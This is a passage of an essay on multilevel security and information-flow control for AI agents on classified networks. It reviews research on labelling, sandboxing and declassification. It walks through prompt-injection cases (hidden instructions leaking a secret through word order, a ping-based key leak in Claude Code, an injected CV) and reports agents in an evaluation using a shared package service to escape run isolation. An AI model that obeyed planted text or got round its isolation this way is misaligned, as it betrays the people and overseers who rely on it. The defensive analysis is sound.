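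The people who built multilevel systems are more doubtful that they are practical. Lipner's explanation, in his statement for Neumann, is economic. A main purpose of such systems was to avoid giving each user several computers, but computers and network connections became cheap, and users found the multilevel systems painful. Companies had no use for the products because they didn't classify information as the government did, and the government didn't buy enough of them. Lipner himself cancelled VAX SVS because he thought the market was too small.

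Software was another obstacle. Irvine, Robb and colleagues argue in *High Assurance Multilevel Services For Off-The-Shelf Workstation Applications* that a multilevel system has to run commercial operating systems and office programs to be useful. This was hard for a CMW because the DIA had made sure that ordinary Unix programs would run unchanged, but by the late 1990s most people's programs ran on Windows. SCO's ability to run Windows 3.1 programs was a selling point for that reason, and NetTop ran a complete copy of Windows at every level.

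Steven Bellovin, in another statement for Neumann, calls multilevel security a dead end. In the late 1990s he tried to use it in a system at AT&T to protect very sensitive internal data. He gave up because the design needed guards in many places to move data between levels, and so many people would have had to write them that he couldn't trust the result. He thinks keeping things apart is the easier part of security, and that most failures occur at the openings that let information through.

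Neumann calls the CMW "a half-way measure" and says full multilevel systems remain unrealistic outside tightly controlled settings. He still sees an obvious need for strong mandatory controls where national security is at stake, and hopes better hardware will make them possible. Lipner would not expect better hardware to be enough, because it would not create a market or spare users the work of downgrading their replies.

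Most of these judgements are about multilevel security in general, and they come from people who had spent years building or studying such systems. None compares the work of analysts who had a multilevel system with that of analysts who didn't. Mannix recommends two studies that would help, one testing whether a true multilevel environment lets commanders decide faster and the other analysing whether the benefits justify the cost.

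## Is a context window like a screen of labelled windows?

Using the CMW as a precedent for AI agents means accepting an argument along these lines:

1. A CMW brought material from several levels together for one task, and an agent's context window does the same.
2. Both need a rule for what may cross from one level to another.
3. Systems that are alike in these two ways run into the same problems.
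4. The CMW's record therefore predicts what will happen with agents.

To test the comparison, suppose an analyst asks an agent for a summary of the week's news from a foreign port. The agent reads a Secret report that a submarine is in dry dock there and an unclassified news item about three cargo ships that arrived on Tuesday. It writes two sentences about the cargo ships, and nothing in them comes from the Secret report. What label should the summary have?

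### Several levels for one task

A context window can hold several security levels at once, as a CMW screen does, but it does not keep them separate. On a CMW the two documents would be in separate windows, each with its own label, and neither would affect the other unless the user pasted something between them. An agent's software joins them into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Any headings between the documents are tokens too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that a document can contain imitation headings, so a model cannot verify from its input where a passage came from. CMW users had a similar problem with programs that drew false labels, which the DIA addressed with the trusted path, a separate channel that a model does not have.

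It is not publicly known whether any model on a classified network reads from several levels at once. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared AI from eight companies for networks at Impact Level 6, which hold material up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which hold more restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks*, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls the upper tier semi-official and reports that some companies were still settling their contracts. The Pentagon also planned to extend GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, from unclassified work to both levels. At the end of August it added a version of ChatGPT to the platform for controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). By September commercial models were also running on classified systems, and suppliers,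 deployment methods and security levels varied between workspaces (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). One official told Vincent that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, although a photo in the same article shows the platform's staff training sailors to build them in July. In October the Pentagon ordered a pilot of AI tools for managing classification decisions, with a small deployment due within six months (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). All this is consistent with a separate copy of a model on each network, and no public account appears to describe a US model that draws on more than one level at a time. These reports do not cover allies' networks.

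The port case could arise anyway. A network approved for Secret can also hold unclassified news, so a model there might read both documents even if nobody had built a multilevel system. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants automated multilevel security for its AI. In it, Ron Wilcom, a contractor, warns that a search tool that ignores classification could give analysts documents they are not cleared to see. He recommends one index with strict filters rather than separate stores for each kind of data. Such filters would protect documents from people without the right clearance, but they would still let everything an analyst is cleared for into the same context window.

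### Who does the merging

Suppose the analyst does the job on a CMW without an agent. The analyst reads both windows and types the same two sentences into an Unclassified window. The system labels them UNCLASSIFIED, because users supply the label for their own typing. If a text editor on the same machine had opened both files and written those sentences, the system would have given them a SECRET information label.

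So the second premise is true, but the CMW had one rule for people and another for programs. Its designers could trust a person with a clearance, who merged the information in their head and usually knew which document a sentence came from. The biggest difference between the two systems is that in an agent, software does the merging, and the CMW's designers refused to trust software, for the reason Margolin gave in 1991.

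*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues that system designers should treat a model as an operating system treats a process, as something untrusted that needs permission before it acts. Its main evidence is that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past defences trained into models. On this view, an agency shouldn't rely on clearing a model as it clears a person, for example by testing it for months and then accepting its summaries without a separate check.

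People can be deceived too, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can rehearse a trick on it a thousand times in private, which isn't possible with a particular analyst. A model also can't be prosecuted. Asking the model which document it used doesn't help much, because the answer comes from the same context window as the summary. The answer is therefore no more trustworthy than the summary and needs its own label.

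### A process that has read two files

A context window is therefore more like a running program that has read several files, such as the editor that stayed open all day, than a screen of labelled windows. The program's output got the join of the labels on everything it had read.

Designers of agent systems have already adopted this rule. In the basic version of the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a model's response takes on the labels of every message in its context. *SPA* (2026) traces such confidentiality rules back to Bell and LaPadula. In the model used for simulations in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026), an agent with a memory keeps the join of those labels from then on.

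If the agent runs in a Secret session under the CMW's rules, its context starts with an UNCLASSIFIED information label. Reading the news item doesn't change the label, but reading the report raises it to SECRET, so the summary is labelled SECRET [S]. If the agent had written the same two sentences before opening the report, they would have been labelled UNCLASSIFIED [S].

A model is worse than an editor at keeping its output independent of secret input. When an editor that holds a Secret file inserts today's date, the date almost certainly doesn't depend on the file. A language model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, and *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that any token may weakly affect any later one. The paper concludes that noninterference, a guarantee that secret input makes no difference to public output, is too strong a target for agents. The summary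 in the port case can therefore only be almost independent of the report, and somebody has to decide how much influence is too much.

In another respect a model is better than an analyst, who cannot erase part of their memory and repeat the work, because a model is easy to rerun with part of its input removed.

Once we compare a context window to a process rather than a screen, we can learn little about agents from even a complete log of pastes between windows. We can learn more from the history of the floating information label, including the lunch note that picked up the morning's labels and the remedy of starting a fresh editor. The third premise holds for problems like these, which follow from the rule for combining labels. It fails for the commercial history, because cheap PCs and the spread of Windows hurt the CMW's sales for reasons unrelated to that rule.

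### A paraphrase has no marked source

When a user pasted between windows, the selection manager had the exact text and both labels, and it could hold the transfer until the user confirmed. A model's paraphrase comes without the exact source text, the labels or a built-in pause for confirmation. Software outside the model can still check and stop an agent when it calls a tool, writes a file or sends a message, since it affects the outside world only in these ways, but it is harder to recover where the information came from.

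*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to tell which inputs an output has used. It counts an input as used if the output copies or transforms it, or if the input determines a decision, a selection or the format. So the summary uses the Secret report if the report's contents led the agent to leave out one of the ships, even though every word comes from the news item. Cases like the port summary occur but are uncommon. In thousands of open-source programs that call language models, 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs made no difference to the output. Judges don't always agree on which inputs these are. On 200 sampled cases, three models and two of the researchers reached an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

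Removing the report and checking whether the summary changes can fail to reveal that the agent used it if another source contains the same information. Suppose the report and the news item both list the three cargo ships. Removing either one leaves the summary unchanged because the other still lists them, so the test would suggest that the agent used neither. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of an input to a prompt, the accuracy of this test fell from 93–97 to 54–69, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

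Another approach is to examine attention, the mechanism inside the model that moves information from one token to another. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has many attention heads, each of which spreads its attention over the earlier text. If no head attends to the report, small changes to the report cannot affect the summary. But in practice every input gets at least a little attention, and Xu and colleagues proved that even a tiny amount does not rule out an influence.

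Their proof constructs a head that divides its attention between one input and the rest of the text. To apply it to the port, let *u* be 1 if the report has the submarine at sea and −1 if it has the submarine in dock. The share of attention that goes to the report is

1 / (1 + e^(−βu)),

where β sets how sharply the head reacts. With β = 20 and the submarine in dock, the share is about two billionths, and the summary follows the news item. If the submarine had sailed, nearly all the attention would switch to the report and the summary would change. A reader who knows how this head works can therefore infer from an ordinary summary about cargo ships that the submarine is still in dock. Xu and colleagues compare this to a branch that a program doesn't take. If a program changes a value only when a secret is true, an unchanged value reveals that the secret is false.

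This head was constructed rather than found in a trained model. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for every input that the output had used, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads each gave that input 1 per cent or more of their attention. Heavy attention also proves little, since a head can attend to a passage without using it.

Their tool, Sightline, therefore estimates whether an input was used, based on patterns of attention learned from labelled examples. Users choose what share of the used inputs it may miss. When set to miss about 1 per cent of used inputs, it correctly ruled out between 44 and 66 per cent of the unused ones, depending on the model. In a test on an agent, it also removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

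This may be good enough for a company's internal documents. With Secret reports, about ten of every thousand summaries that used a Secret report would lose the label. The rate is also an average that holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and somebody who writes a document to deceive the tool will make sure they don't. A tool like this could still do the job Woodward gave the information label, which was to suggest how far somebody might lower the sensitivity label.

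*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes an approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that suits the port case better. Their system estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. This is like using the freshly started editor, except that software does the restarting. Here the second run would have only the analyst's request and the news item. Since the report was never in that context, an UNCLASSIFIED label no longer depends on an estimate of what the model used. If the estimate was wrong, the summary may be worse, but it cannot contain anything from the report.

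A small leak remains, because something that has read the report chooses which documents the second run may see. Including or excluding each document can carry one bit, so 20 documents give about a million possible selections, which a hostile program could use as a code.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) takes a stricter approach by keeping classified text out of the main model's context. The agent writes code that handles a classified file as a sealed value, which prints only as asterisks. The code can pass the value to a second, trusted model and get back a summary that is also sealed, and the compiler rejects any program that would print or send the contents. In the port case, the main model would read only the news item, so its summary would be unclassified. If the analyst wanted a summary of both documents, the trusted model would have to write it, and the result would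 stay sealed. The agent would also have to decide whether it needed the report without having read it, just as Woodward's analysts had to guess a label at login.

### Faster than anyone can confirm

Sun gave an analyst 120 seconds to confirm a paste. Bhattarai and Vu, who want a program outside the model to authorise each of an agent's actions, set a target of under 50 milliseconds for a typical check. At that speed the program could make 2,400 checks in the time Sun allowed for one. The target shows why a dialog box for every transfer would not work, because either the agent would spend most of its time waiting or its user would get into the habit of clicking "yes".

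Designers have responded by asking users to approve only risky actions, which requires a correct list of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a gap in the list used by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and put them in the name of the computer to be tested. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker.

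Treating the agent as a process avoids much of this. When an editor on a CMW opened a second file, the editor's label rose automatically, so nobody had to confirm anything. An agent could likewise read and combine documents at full speed as its label rose, and a person would need to step in only when information was about to leave at a lower label.

The reviewer would have a harder job than the analyst who confirmed a paste. They have to know what is in the report to be sure that the port summary contains nothing from it. This is easy with two documents, but an agent may have read two hundred.

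### Hostile text in the news item

Suppose somebody has hidden an instruction in the news item, in white text on a white background, to list the cargo ships in alphabetical order if another document places the submarine in dock. The agent obeys, and its summary is still two sentences about cargo ships, in which every word could have come from the news item. But whoever planted the instruction can infer from the order of the names whether the Secret report places the submarine in dock.

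This is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. It resembles the macro in a Confidential file that ran with a Top Secret user's permissions. In both, instructions in a document with a low label run with the access of the user or model that opens it.

The old defence of labelling output with the join of its sources' labels still works, because the join doesn't depend on what anybody told the model to do. The summary is SECRET, so the attacker cannot read it. The innocent summary gets the same label, even though it looks absurd there, because the two summaries could be identical word for word and no reviewer could tell them apart by reading them.

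A Trojan horse had to be a program, though, and a site could control which programs its users installed. Injected text only has to be read by the agent, whose whole job is often to read text from strangers. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone cannot guarantee that an agent will resist the attack, because a model that relies on content to tell commands from data can be fooled by that content. They say this doesn't mean every agent will fall for the attack.

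Their remedy puts the labels and checks outside the model, much as the selection manager sat outside the programs on a CMW. A model could propose to email the report's contents, but the checking program would block the email unless a separate, logged declassification had come first. One of their sample rules stops an agent from opening confidential material without the user's consent, but only if the *most recent* input was untrusted. If the agent read the news item and then a harmless message from a colleague, the rule would no longer stop it from opening the report. A floating label would avoid this gap because it would still record the news item.

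Confidentiality labels don't stop injections that distort an agent's output without leaking a secret. Štorek and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants. One CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so although the candidate lacks the required experience. By their measure of influence, the instruction contributed 82 bits to the recommendation, while the employer's criteria contributed only 27. A hostile news item could distort a Secret assessment in the same way, and the Bell-LaPadula rules would allow it because they let a Secret program read anything below its level.

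Preventing this requires a second set of labels that record how much the system trusts each source. *SPA* describes the usual rule, Kenneth Biba's, under which untrusted data must not influence actions that need trusted input. The CMW's markings could have carried a rough version of this label, and Woodward's plan to catch viruses with a special marking was a step in that direction.

An agent may exploit a covert channel without an attacker directing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on evaluation tasks with some of their safeguards switched off, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had isolated the runs from one another, but the agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to pass messages between runs and reach the internet. A CMW designer would have recognised the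 shared service as a covert channel, but would have expected a hostile programmer to be behind its use.

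## How labels spread through an agent's work, and what slows them

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through a computation and checks them where data leaves. In an agent, the software checks the labels on each tool call, such as "send this email", against a policy for that tool before running the call.

The call takes the join of the labels on everything in the model's context. FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tracks two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read something. When two lists are combined, only the names on both remain, as with release markings on a CMW. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a single untrusted source makes the whole output untrusted.

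This is the floating label again, but now it can block things. On a CMW it told people what a file contained and had no effect on access, whereas in an agent it decides which calls go through. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may make a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to make it.
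- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

In the tests, a tool may send data out if either the agent has read nothing untrusted or the recipient is allowed to read the data. An agent that has read nothing untrusted may therefore send confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, because the designers assume that the user intended it. The Bell-LaPadula rules forbid such a transfer no matter who asked for it. A classified network would need to check every time that the recipient is allowed to read the data, so it would probably block more calls than were blocked in the tests.

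Letting a floating label control actions also brings back the covert channel that a single floating label would have created on a CMW. Suppose an agent that has read a Secret report can message a second agent, which posts hourly updates on an unclassified page. Each message raises the second agent's label and makes its next update fail, so the first agent can leak the report through the gaps in the updates. FIDES prevents an agent from copying secret data directly to a public place, a property called explicit secrecy, but it is not designed to stop this kind of leak, and an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. According to the FIDES paper, a full guarantee would be too restrictive, because it would in effect ban any call that might write public data after any call that might read a secret.

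The more common problem is label creep. Each read can raise an agent's label and nothing lowers it, so the policy eventually blocks harmless calls.

### Ten tool calls

Gregory and colleagues measure label creep with a simple fraction:

utility loss = tool calls made in a high-sensitivity state / all tool calls.

A call counts as high if it brings in sensitive data or if the agent making it has already seen some. Suppose an analyst's request about the foreign port takes ten tool calls. The third opens the Secret report, and the fifth and eighth use its contents. The other seven deal only with cargo ships and don't need the report.

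| Who makes the calls | Calls in the high state | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent makes all ten in order | 3 to 10 | 0.8 |
| One agent makes all ten, leaving the three Secret calls until last | The last three | 0.3 |
| A second agent makes calls 3, 5 and 8 | 3, 5 and 8 | 0.3 |
| A second agent makes calls 3 and 5, a third makes call 8, and the message between them passes through the first | 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10 | 0.5 |

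In the last row, the first agent never needed the report, but just relaying a message about it raised the agent's label for calls 9 and 10.

Gregory and colleagues call this avoidable part the excess loss. To find it, they compare each layout with an ideal one, which has a direct link wherever one agent needs another's output and no other links. With a direct link between the second and third agents, the loss in the last row would fall to 0.3, so the excess is 0.2. The single agent in the first row has the highest loss but no excess, because it has no messages to reroute. Excess loss therefore measures how well the agents are connected, but not how well the work is divided among them.

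### What the simulation found

Gregory and colleagues' simulator contains no language model. It randomly generates tasks as sets of tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and assigns the calls to agents. They used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each for most of their experiments.

The comparison covered ten layouts. In a mesh, every agent is linked to every other, while in a ring each is linked to two neighbours. In a star, all messages pass through a central orchestrator, and in a hierarchy they pass up and down through managers and a supervisor. The other six were five random networks and the ideal layout.

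With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh had none. The star's orchestrator makes no tool calls, so it can add to the loss only by passing its raised label to the agents it serves. In a separate test with one sensitive call per task, the excess grew with task length.

Across the nine layouts other than the ideal one, loss fell as density (the share of possible links that exist) rose. The rank correlation was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Loss increased with the average number of steps between two agents; the correlation was 0.87 when half the calls were sensitive.

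These correlations partly reflect how the simulator works. Simulated agents pass on only the data that a later call needs, and they pass on nothing when they hand over a turn. An extra link can therefore shorten a route but never carry an unnecessary message. Real agents often send each other long summaries of their work, so more links might spread labels faster.

Gregory and colleagues tried 5 to 20 agents with ten sensitive calls per task. Adding agents reduced the loss, because each agent's context keeps some data apart from the rest, but it also created more links to monitor. A mesh grows from 10 links with 5 agents to 190 with 20. In the star, ring and hierarchy, the total loss fell but the excess mostly rose, because these layouts add few direct links as they grow.

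Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, as an organisation might by letting one agent handle all its banking data, reduced the loss in every layout. It helped the ideal layout most, so the other layouts' excess loss over the ideal rose.

The paper also suggests sparse random networks as a compromise, such as one where each possible link has a 30 per cent chance of existing. On average, such a network has 70 per cent fewer links than a mesh. But the five-agent network that Gregory and colleagues drew happened to have seven of the ten possible links, only 30 per cent fewer than a mesh. It did better than the ring, but with so many links, its result is weak support for sparse networks.

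They conclude that design can reduce the loss but cannot prevent it, and that agents will also need some form of declassification. This conclusion is sound, and one hardly needs a simulation to reach it. No layout can lift the restrictions on a call that depends on secret data, and these sensitive calls count towards the loss. If ten of twenty calls are sensitive, the loss is at least half.

The percentages are less useful as forecasts. Real tasks aren't random, and the simulator has only two labels, so it leaves out compartments, where joining two labels can produce one that nobody on the team is cleared for. More importantly, the policy doesn't necessarily block a call made in the high state. An agent that works entirely inside a Secret network could make every call at Secret, for a loss of 1, without the policy blocking anything until somebody tried to send the result to a lower network.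 Measuring how much work the spread of labels prevents would require tests with real models and policies.

### Hiding data from the planner

FIDES labels individual pieces of data and hides restricted data from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in a later call, and FIDES then fills in the contents. For example, an agent can forward three emails without the planner reading any of them.

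The planner summarises the emails by passing the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The summary goes into another variable, whose label is the join of its sources' labels. The planner can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because one bit is too small to hold a malicious instruction. The restriction protects integrity much better than confidentiality, because one bit is enough to reveal whether the submarine is in dock in the port case.

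The FIDES paper tests the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack applications. An ordinary planner without policy checks followed 152 injected instructions, but no real attack succeeded against any planner with the checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when there were no attacks.

| Application | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
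|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the task completions lost to the checks in every category except travel. There, many tools could run even after the agent had read untrusted data, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables outweighed the benefit. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy should stop.

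Hiding data also means that an agent may act on too little information. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It couldn't see the transaction's subject line, so it judged by the amount and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

In these tests, however, FIDES hid data only because of its integrity label. Confidential data from a trusted source went straight into the planner's context. The results are therefore good evidence that variables slow the spread of "untrusted", but only indirect evidence that they would slow the spread of "Secret", although the mechanism is the same.

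Kolluri and colleagues built a successor called Prudentia, which gives its planner the labels and policies so it can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents as trusted. If an untrusted email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential call finished 24.3 per cent. Basic information-flow control raised this to 35.5 per cent, FIDES to 50.1 and Prudentia to 59.1. Labels can therefore reduce interruptions as well as cause them, because a call that passes the check needs no approval. No people took part, and the researchers assumed that a user would approve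 whatever a successful task required. Prudentia also has no equivalent of endorsement for confidentiality labels, so it helps less when an agent has read something Secret.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

An answer may need only a few of the documents in an agent's context. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a lower label that would still support the same answer. Their system works as follows:

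1. The model writes an answer *y* from all the documents, *C*.
2. The system picks a lower label *L* and keeps only the documents at or below it, C_L.
3. It measures how likely the model would have been to write *y* from those documents alone. The score *U* is higher when the model finds the answer less surprising.
4. It accepts *L* if U(y, C) − U(y, C_L) ≤ λ, where λ is the largest drop the designers will tolerate, and then tries still lower labels.
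5. The model writes a new answer from the documents that remain, and the user gets only this one.

Xu and colleagues warn that any method that drops labels may miss a real influence. Here, a missed influence can only make the answer worse, because the model rewrites it without the removed documents. The choice of label can still reveal whether the system managed to lower the label, but with only two labels this leaks at most one bit per answer.

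Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, which can be combined in more than 16,000 ways, and the method had to find every minimal set that was enough to answer the question. It got 86 per cent of the questions exactly right. When the researchers asked the models which documents they had used, the larger model was right 13 per cent of the time and the smaller one less than 2 per cent. An agent's own account of its sources is therefore a bad basis for a label.

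The system did worse on news articles. When a better label was possible, it found it for 57 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger one, even when the search tool always retrieved the right articles. About a fifth of the improved labels left out an article that the answer needed. In most tests, the researchers also used their dataset's correct answers as *y*, whereas a deployed system would have to use what the model wrote.

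They also tested the method on tool-using agents, and report that it gave a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85 per cent of cases. That test had only 40 conversations, and its labels recorded trust rather than secrecy. The method also needs extra runs of the model. With two labels, it needs one run to score the answer and another to rewrite it, but in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of documents.

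Štorek and colleagues measure how strongly a passage influences a model's output, rather than treating influence as yes or no. They calculate how much slight changes to the model's internal representation of the passage would shift the output, so a policy can intervene only when the effect is large. This could reduce label creep, but a threshold suits integrity better than secrecy, because a small effect can still reveal a one-bit secret.

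### Planning before anything is read

An agent that makes its whole plan before reading any data keeps that data out of the planner's context. In *SPA*, the planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan in a small, restricted language. The software traces the labels through every step and rejects the plan before any tool runs if a step would break a policy. The planner never sees the results, so they can't raise its label or change the plan.

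For the port request, a plan could send the news item to one quarantined model and the Secret report to another. The first result would be labeled UNCLASSIFIED and the second SECRET, even though both came from the same request.

SPA also blocks a leak that FIDES does not. Suppose the plan posts one of two harmless notices, depending on whether the submarine is in dock. The choice of notice reveals the answer, so SPA gives every step inside such a branch the label of the condition. Both notices become SECRET, and the software rejects the plan.

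SPA keeps labels from building up on the agent between requests by storing each result with its own label and showing the planner only a description of it. The label affects a later plan only if that plan uses the result. With the checks on, later requests successfully reused an earlier result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where the agent had stored one.

Turning on the checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent, and the software rejected about half of all plans. The checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.4 per cent to zero, a small gain because planning first had already stopped almost all attacks. AgentDojo's attacks are a weak test of delayed attacks, such as a false account number that the agent stores one day and pays the next.

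Most of the rejected plans would have passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. A confidentiality check alone would probably have blocked fewer plans, but *SPA* doesn't test one separately. The tests in *SPA*, like those of FIDES and Prudentia, used office tasks rather than documents with military classifications, while Siddiqui and colleagues used invented personal records, news articles and short conversations.

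A fixed plan also works poorly for open-ended work. The planner has to predict which documents will matter, as Woodward's analysts did at login, and SPA does not let it revise the plan after seeing the results.

### A fresh sub-agent for each sensitive read

The design closest to a CMW lets the agent read and replan freely, with a label that rises as it reads. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) introduces ELBA, a system in which the agent acts by writing short Haskell programs. For labels, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a floating "current label" for each computation. Reading data raises the current label, and LIO stops the program if it then tries to write somewhere the label doesn't allow.

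An agent can keep its label low by starting an isolated sub-agent. The sub-agent's label rises as it reads, but the main agent's doesn't. The result comes back sealed, and the main agent can pass it to another tool without opening it. A CMW user could do something similar by opening a sensitive file in a new editor, although the editor's output wasn't sealed.

In the port case, the main agent could start a sub-agent to read the Secret report and write an assessment. The main agent could then send the sealed assessment to a Secret folder and write the cargo summary itself, with its own label still at UNCLASSIFIED. Unlike the quarantined model in FIDES, the sub-agent can use tools as long as its current label permits each call, so it could search for a second Secret report if the first one mentioned it.

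Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four models from 2026. With the policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL, an earlier system that writes its program before reading any data, completed 4 to 6. Without the policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18, so the policies reduced the number of tasks it completed by between a third and a half. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever it needs to respond to new data.

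None of the benchmark's attacks worked on any of the models, even without policies. To test the policies, Zhou and colleagues altered ELBA so that a sub-agent that read an injected instruction received it as its task. In 735 runs per model, between 16 and 42 per cent of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. This is better evidence than an ordinary attack test, because it doesn't depend on how well a model resists injected instructions. The policies also gave some protection for secrecy, because they blocked web requests after an agent had read sensitive data.

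The benefit depends on how the agent divides its work. If the main agent opens the sealed assessment, the agent's label rises to SECRET and stays there, just as if it had read the report directly. It has to open the assessment whenever its next step depends on what the assessment says. If the analyst wants to know whether the cargo ships arrived because the submarine was in dock, some model must read both sources, and its answer will be SECRET no matter how many sub-agents the main agent uses.

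## Releasing an agent's output to a lower level

Because of label creep, nearly everything an agent writes after reading a Secret report is labelled Secret, including sentences about cargo ships. Before anyone with a lower clearance can read those sentences, a person or a program has to decide they are safe to release. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security*, an essay by Rick Smith, distinguishes this decision from the access decisions that labels automate. Smith uses the term "information flow problem" for keeping a Top Secret document away from a reader cleared only for Secret. The sanitisation problem arises when somebody removes everything above Secret from the document, because readers cleared for Secret should then be able to see it. Smith thinks automated access restrictions can solve the information flow problem only with great difficulty and can hardly solve the sanitisation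 problem at all.

Military work constantly needs sanitisation. In Smith's example, intelligence staff identify a target and tell the mission planners. The planners brief the units that will carry out the mission, and those units brief support and maintenance crews. Each group tends to work at a lower level than the one before, but the Bell-LaPadula rules let data move only upwards.

### What a language model changes

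Smith gives two reasons why sanitising is hard to automate. First, programs hide data from their users. A Word file may still contain text that its owner tried to delete, and copying a passage can carry deleted text into another file. Second, it takes some intelligence to tell more sensitive information from less sensitive, especially when nobody has marked the material.

A capable language model can supply much of the intelligence needed to review an agent's output before release. It can compare a summary with a Secret report and recognise a paraphrase, which no access rule can do. It still lacks facts that appear in neither document. For example, it may classify a date as harmless when releasing it would expose an informant, because only three people knew the date.

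If an agent writes its summary as new plain text, the summary has no revision history or deleted paragraphs, but it can still contain hidden data. The agent may have used a deleted paragraph in the source file that the analyst never saw. The summary can also carry information in a form that no viewer displays, as in the port case, where the order of the ships' names could reveal whether the submarine was in dock. A tool can find and strip deleted text from a Word file, but it would find nothing to strip from the list of three ships, because the information is in the order of the names.

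### Release by fixed rules

Trusted Solaris handled sanitisation by asking an authorised user to confirm each transfer. Designers of agent systems have also tried using a second model to judge the content, or a program that applies fixed rules.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to control teams of agents. The software labels a request, for example as involving sensitive data or passwords, and copies those labels to every message, rewrite and summary that follows. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email outside the organisation, until it can examine the whole chain of work. The rules block the email if protected data would reach an outside recipient. They let other held actions proceed only if the task requires them and somebody has authorised the target. A model may point to evidence, but no explanation it gives can clear a label.

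In the port case, rules like these would block both the cargo summary and a summary that described the submarine, because each came from an agent that had read the report. This is safe, but it does not solve the sanitisation problem.

Some of the rules' input also comes from a model, which assigns the initial labels and works out what each step did. In tests on four collections of harmful tasks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent, while agents still completed about nine in ten harmless tasks. When attackers tried to hide the evidence that the rules rely on, 22.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. Some attacks got through because the software had lost the link between two steps, and some harmless actions stalled because the authorisation records were incomplete.

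Coverage depended on how many risks had been listed beforehand. Attacks succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time with four risk labels instead of the usual seven, and 8.9 per cent of the time with fourteen. The longer list also raised the false alarm rate from 5.4 to 7.4 per cent. These tests covered prompt injection, dangerous code and misuse of tools, so they are only indirect evidence about whether fixed rules can pick out a passage fit for release.

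### Release by a second model

FlowSeal, a system from Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, lets a model make that judgement. They designed it for personal assistants that hold private data, such as a relative's medical diagnosis. It handles an outgoing message as follows:

1. Software outside the agent keeps a list of the protected records that may have influenced the agent.
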